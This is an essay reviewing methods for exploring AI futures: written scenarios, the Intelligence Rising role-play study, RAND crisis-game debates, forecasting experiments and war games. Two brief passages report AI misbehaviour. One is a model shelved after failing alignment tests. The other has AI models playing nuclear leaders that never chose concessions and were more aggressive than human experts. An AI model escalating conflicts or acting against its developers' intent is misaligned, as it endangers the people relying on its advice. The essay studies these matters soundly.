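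The same evidence counts against the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, in which progress has slowed even further by late 2026. The centre never called this scenario likely, but planners using its scenarios should now give it less weight.

### Scenario scrutiny

After publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project proposed also using detailed scenarios to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next. For instance, if the policy is to beat China to AGI, the writer has to decide what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese research, sell China access or wait, and each choice would lead to a different outcome.

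The writer must also check whether the story's world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. A treaty fails this check if a country could gain by cheating and the writer has just assumed that it won't. The AI Futures Project found a related problem in its own plan. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, but realised that much of the technology for verifying one didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

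One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim, so a scenario in which everyone acts sensibly may be a poor test of a policy. The post allows irrational behaviour if the author explains it, but an author who has to justify every impulsive decision will probably write too few of them.

Scenario scrutiny is a less demanding test of a plan than scenario planning. It checks whether the plan could work in at least one believable world, while scenario planning examines how it would do in several. The post acknowledges that passing its test is not enough, and warns that people tend to overrate the likelihood of a future they have imagined in detail.

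Their longest attempt so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full text of Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the deal and tries to predict its consequences, but does not expect it to happen. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asks for scenarios about an indefinite halt and a single international AI project.

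Plan A's detail has already helped critics. According to Larsen, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought objected that the plan allows a huge stock of computing power to build up, which companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. This flaw would have been much harder to spot in a general call for cooperation.

### The case for role-play

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares nine ways of thinking about what AI might bring. Novels and films are imaginative, but they have to entertain, and they tend to portray AI as robots because a computer network is hard to film. Individual experts argue carefully, but their predictions are poor. Surveys show what people believe but not why. Data on past trends are difficult to extend into the future, although the data themselves are hard to dispute.

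Avin concludes that no method is best at everything but that people underuse realistic role-play. Role-play can draw on the trends and expert arguments that other methods produce, and it lets people with different knowledge and interests explore a future together. Its weaknesses, according to Avin, are that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session and that much depends on the facilitator. The comparison rests on Avin's judgement rather than a test of the methods. Its conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising.

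The strongest reason to add players is that whoever writes a scenario chooses every actor's moves, so China does what the writer thinks China would do. A scenario planner could answer that outside reviewers correct wrong guesses, as they did with the Centre for Future Generations' arms race scenario, and that writers have months to think, while players have minutes. Written scenarios can also follow slow changes among many actors, such as hospitals adopting AI or workers changing jobs, and can present two endings side by side. A game follows only one path, so if the Chinese team blockades Taiwan in the third round, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

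This works well for slow changes, but less well for crises in which a few rivals react to one another. Reviewers mostly respond to what is on the page, so they are more likely to overlook a missing move than a bad one. After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a reader complained that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies. In a role-play, someone playing the president could have tried that in the first turn. Role-play is therefore most useful for finding moves that the writers missed, and writing for working out where those moves lead. AI 2027 combined the two, although its writers still decided which of the players' ideas to use.

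## What role-play can and cannot show

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2025 study of 43 Intelligence Rising games is the fullest record of what players do in an AI role-play. The games ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. The study describes what tended to happen in them and draws lessons for governments. How far a lesson can be trusted depends on whether it came from the players' choices, the game's rules or the facilitators' judgement.

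### What happened in 43 games

Three of the study's four authors, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, helped design the game and ran all the sessions. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of them and led a structured elicitation, which gathers people's judgements separately before they discuss them. Each facilitator reread notes on their own games and listed lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour and how their own views had changed. The three then worked together to sort their answers into clusters.

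Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the games. About a quarter of the games also had a report written for the client, but much of the study relies on memory. The facilitators acknowledge that their answers were not independent, because they had been swapping lessons for years. They also give few counts, mostly saying that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few".

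The players differed from typical officials and executives. In at least 25 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another and tended to leave safety until late. Governments usually joined the race by backing a company. Theft of research was one of the most common events, and it often changed the ending because the side with the best hackers was often not the side with the best AI. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked the leader to stop it finishing. Players agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party broke the agreement. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative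 AI for safety reasons, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

### Results that came from the rules

Some of these results were close to inevitable. The designers built the game so that companies outrun governments that don't act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. The facilitators also report that China found it easier than the United States to nationalise an AI company, but they made the American team pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. They describe China as more consistent, but only the American team faces elections. These assumptions may be sensible, but the game can't confirm them because it starts from them.

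A close race is dangerous partly because more systems have to be safe. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and one unsafe system was then enough to cause a bad ending. Suppose each system has a 0.8 chance of being safe. A single winner then leads to a good ending 80% of the time. If three teams finish together, all three systems have to be safe, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, even though each team was as careful as the single winner.

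This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently and that a safe AI can't protect anyone from an unsafe one. If all three teams used the same safety method, and it worked for all of them or none, the chance would stay at 0.8. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and playing more games wouldn't settle it.

Other results came more from the players. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. Some players on government teams were still working on misinformation when companies were close to automating much of the economy. The broken agreements came from both the players and the game. Players chose to cheat, but the facilitator sometimes prompted them by secretly asking each party whether it would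 comply or defect, and a team could win the game by reaching advanced AI first.

### Why nobody delayed

In 43 games, no team on the verge of success chose to delay. The true rate of delay is probably below 7% for players like these in this game, because if teams delayed in 7% of games, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 would be about 4% (0.93^43). The limit should be a little higher, since not every game reached that choice and the same three people ran them all. The result is weaker evidence about whether a real company would stop.

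A player's reasons for deploying an unsafe system near the end of a game don't apply to real companies. The player would give up a possible win by delaying, and has no real customers to harm or employees who might resign. After four hours, people may also want to see how the dice fall. Players were more willing to stop earlier in the game. The facilitators report that a pause before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though they thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

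OpenAI has since held back a real model, dropping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend.

This was an easier decision than the one in the game. OpenAI had test results showing a problem, whereas players know only that they may roll badly. The company gave up one release and stayed in the race. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a short delay for safety, but much weaker evidence of what the same company would do if waiting might let a rival finish first and take everything.

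### An old argument about games

Researchers at RAND debated the value of such exercises long before there were any about AI. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated a series of drafts within RAND about crisis games, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

Levine feared that people who had played through one plausible future would start to think it probable, because it felt more real than the futures they hadn't played. He also objected that both the history and the people in a game are fake, since players seldom resemble the leaders they portray. Readers will probably take a game's result for a policy conclusion if the write-up makes it sound like one.

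The 43-game study gives him some support. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race because they saw players in the Chinese role take safety at least as seriously as those in the American one. But the players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable portraying China. The games therefore showed how mostly Western players with an interest in AI imagine a Chinese government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommend that governments explore nationalisation early, but the games did not test this, and a reader could easily assume they had.

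Jones replied that a designer could start from today's newspapers and add only future equipment, because old rivalries tend to last. He admitted that this was imperfect but thought it better than preparing to refight the last war. His approach works well for the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, one of his examples, but less well for AI, because people disagree about what the future technology will be.

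Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a deeper defence of games. He argued that a proper game has at least two groups of decision-makers who don't know each other's plans, so bluffs and misunderstandings arise that one person, or one team working together, can't produce. He compared the designer to someone who has hidden a face in a picture and can no longer tell how hard it is to find. In *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, Schelling (1987) turned this into an "impossibility theorem" that nobody, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

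Players sometimes surprise designers. A participant in early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the first one was meant to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because everyone expected the crisis to turn nuclear quickly. After many games, hardly anything had happened at the headquarters. The results can also vary with the game's design. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two divisions at RAND created Cold War games in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Anyone who had seen only one set of games would have misjudged how much they could show.

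*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) takes a position between Levine's and Schelling's. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can point to possibilities and to causes worth investigating, but it can't predict, because too much depends on what the designers left out. Games can also produce what Rubel calls "valid-looking garbage". For example, if an umpire looks up a weapon's effects in the wrong table, every decision that follows from the result is tainted.

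Rubel trusts games more when something in them is not simulated. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that the law required it to ask formally for federal help in a disaster, not just wait for it. In Intelligence Rising the chips and missiles are imaginary, but real people negotiate, trying to reach a deal before time runs out, and they usually fail. The 43 games therefore support the claim that last-minute treaties are hard to write more strongly than the claim that a blockade of Taiwan would slow AI without stopping it.

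What a game can show also depends on its purpose. A 2020 review by Bartels, cited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, distinguishes four kinds of policy game. Some are used to bring out how experts think a problem works, some to compare decisions under different conditions, some to look for new options, and some to judge players' decisions against a standard. Alongside its teaching, Intelligence Rising can be used reasonably well to bring out experts' thinking and look for new options. But supporting the claim that nationalisation improves the odds of a good outcome would require comparing otherwise similar games with and without nationalisation, and the study has no such comparison.

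### Role-play as a forecasting method

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a series of American games about Vietnam that look accurate in hindsight. The organisers of the first, held in 1962, concluded that if US troops went in, "they will be there for some time". Later games with different players and designs gave similar results. But people are more likely to write about games whose predictions came true, so a fair test needs to compare several methods on the same set of conflicts.

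Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, ran such a test on six real conflicts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green 2002). Some participants read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Other participants, all students, role-played the parties to the dispute, and the decision they reached served as the forecast.

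*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts. Students using their own judgement were right in 32% of 357 forecasts, the 23 game theorists in 31% of 102, and the role-players in 62% of 105. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a cheaper method, in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. They were right 45% of the time.

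Green then worked with Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, to test whether the acting was necessary. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they asked naval postgraduates and university students to imagine themselves in each party's position and predict what it would do. Doing so didn't improve their forecasts. When groups of novices played the same nine conflicts against one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Schelling's claim that interaction adds something hard thinking can't is difficult to test, but these results are good evidence for it.

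One reason for caution is that Green chose the conflicts. A later test combined five conflicts from earlier research with three new ones and got much the same result, but eight is still a small number. Many groups played each conflict, so the 105 forecasts are not 105 independent tests. The participants who didn't role-play were also a weak baseline. Knowledge at Wharton reports that unaided guesses in the first experiment were no better than chance. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued that flaws in the design had favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real lead was probably larger, but he is not a neutral judge because he was Green's collaborator.

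Even if the results are right, they may not carry over to AI. The first experiment used labour, commercial and civil disputes, and Armstrong found that role-play predicts best when two parties respond to a large change. Intelligence Rising usually has four teams and covers a decade, and each decision changes the situation for the next one, so errors build up. Nobody has experience of governing a world with AGI, whereas students have some idea of how a union behaves in a strike.

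It is also too early to check the players' decisions against real events. The game's pace of AI progress has held up well, but this supports the designers' forecast rather than role-play, since the players had no say in the technology tree. Organisers could test role-play by having many groups act out a real AI dispute that will end within months, such as a negotiation over chip exports, and publishing the groups' decisions before the outcome is known.

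### Controlled games and AI players

Another remedy is to run the same game repeatedly and change one thing. *Algorithmic Stability*, by Jensen, Atalan and Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two such exercises from 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, had to manage a crisis with an invented nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned them to two conditions. In one, players knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and in the other they didn't. Everything else was identical, including the rival's moves, which the researchers had secretly scripted.

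Players in the two conditions mostly made similar choices and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, but in the last round, those who didn't know about the rival's AI chose a more aggressive conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues take the similarities as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises escalate. However, an experiment with 29 people can detect only large effects, and the players talked to one another before choosing, so there were fewer than 29 independent decisions. The one difference is also weak evidence, because the team made at least six comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The researchers call for more players and more conditions.

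Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* was a larger experiment, in which 580 people played in 115 teams. It tested how cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems affect a crisis. Each game had two moves, no opposing team and no adjudication. Both experiments got a clean comparison by leaving out live opponents, but this also removed most of the bluffing and misunderstanding that Schelling valued.

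AI models can supply live opponents for as many games as a researcher can afford. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In open-ended games, Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. In games with a deadline, Claude won only two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

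These games show how the AI models behave, but they are a poor guide to what a human president would do. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which AI players were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same crisis, and the differences among the three models suggest that a newer one could behave differently. The games cost little to run and can expose loopholes in a set of rules before people play. They would also be directly relevant if governments started taking advice from these systems.

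### What players learn

Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, so the fairest test of it may be what its players learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it can change beliefs a great deal. Their impression, from talking to players during and just after games, is that players become more willing to discuss drastic change from AI, pay more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and discover how easily other people's goals can wreck a good plan.

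A more rigorous evaluation, using surveys and interviews, was under way when the study came out in 2025. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list it as forthcoming work by Mani and colleagues. Lara Mani helped develop the online edition of the game, so an evaluation by outsiders would also be useful. Ideally, the outsiders would question players before the game and again some months later, and compare them with people who had spent the same four hours reading a scenario or listening to a lecture.

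It would also have to distinguish learning from persuasion. The designers deliberately sped up AI progress in the game so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had thought. That pace turned out to be fairly realistic, so players who changed their minds were probably better informed afterwards. But a game with the wrong pace could have been just as vivid, and might have changed players' minds just as much.
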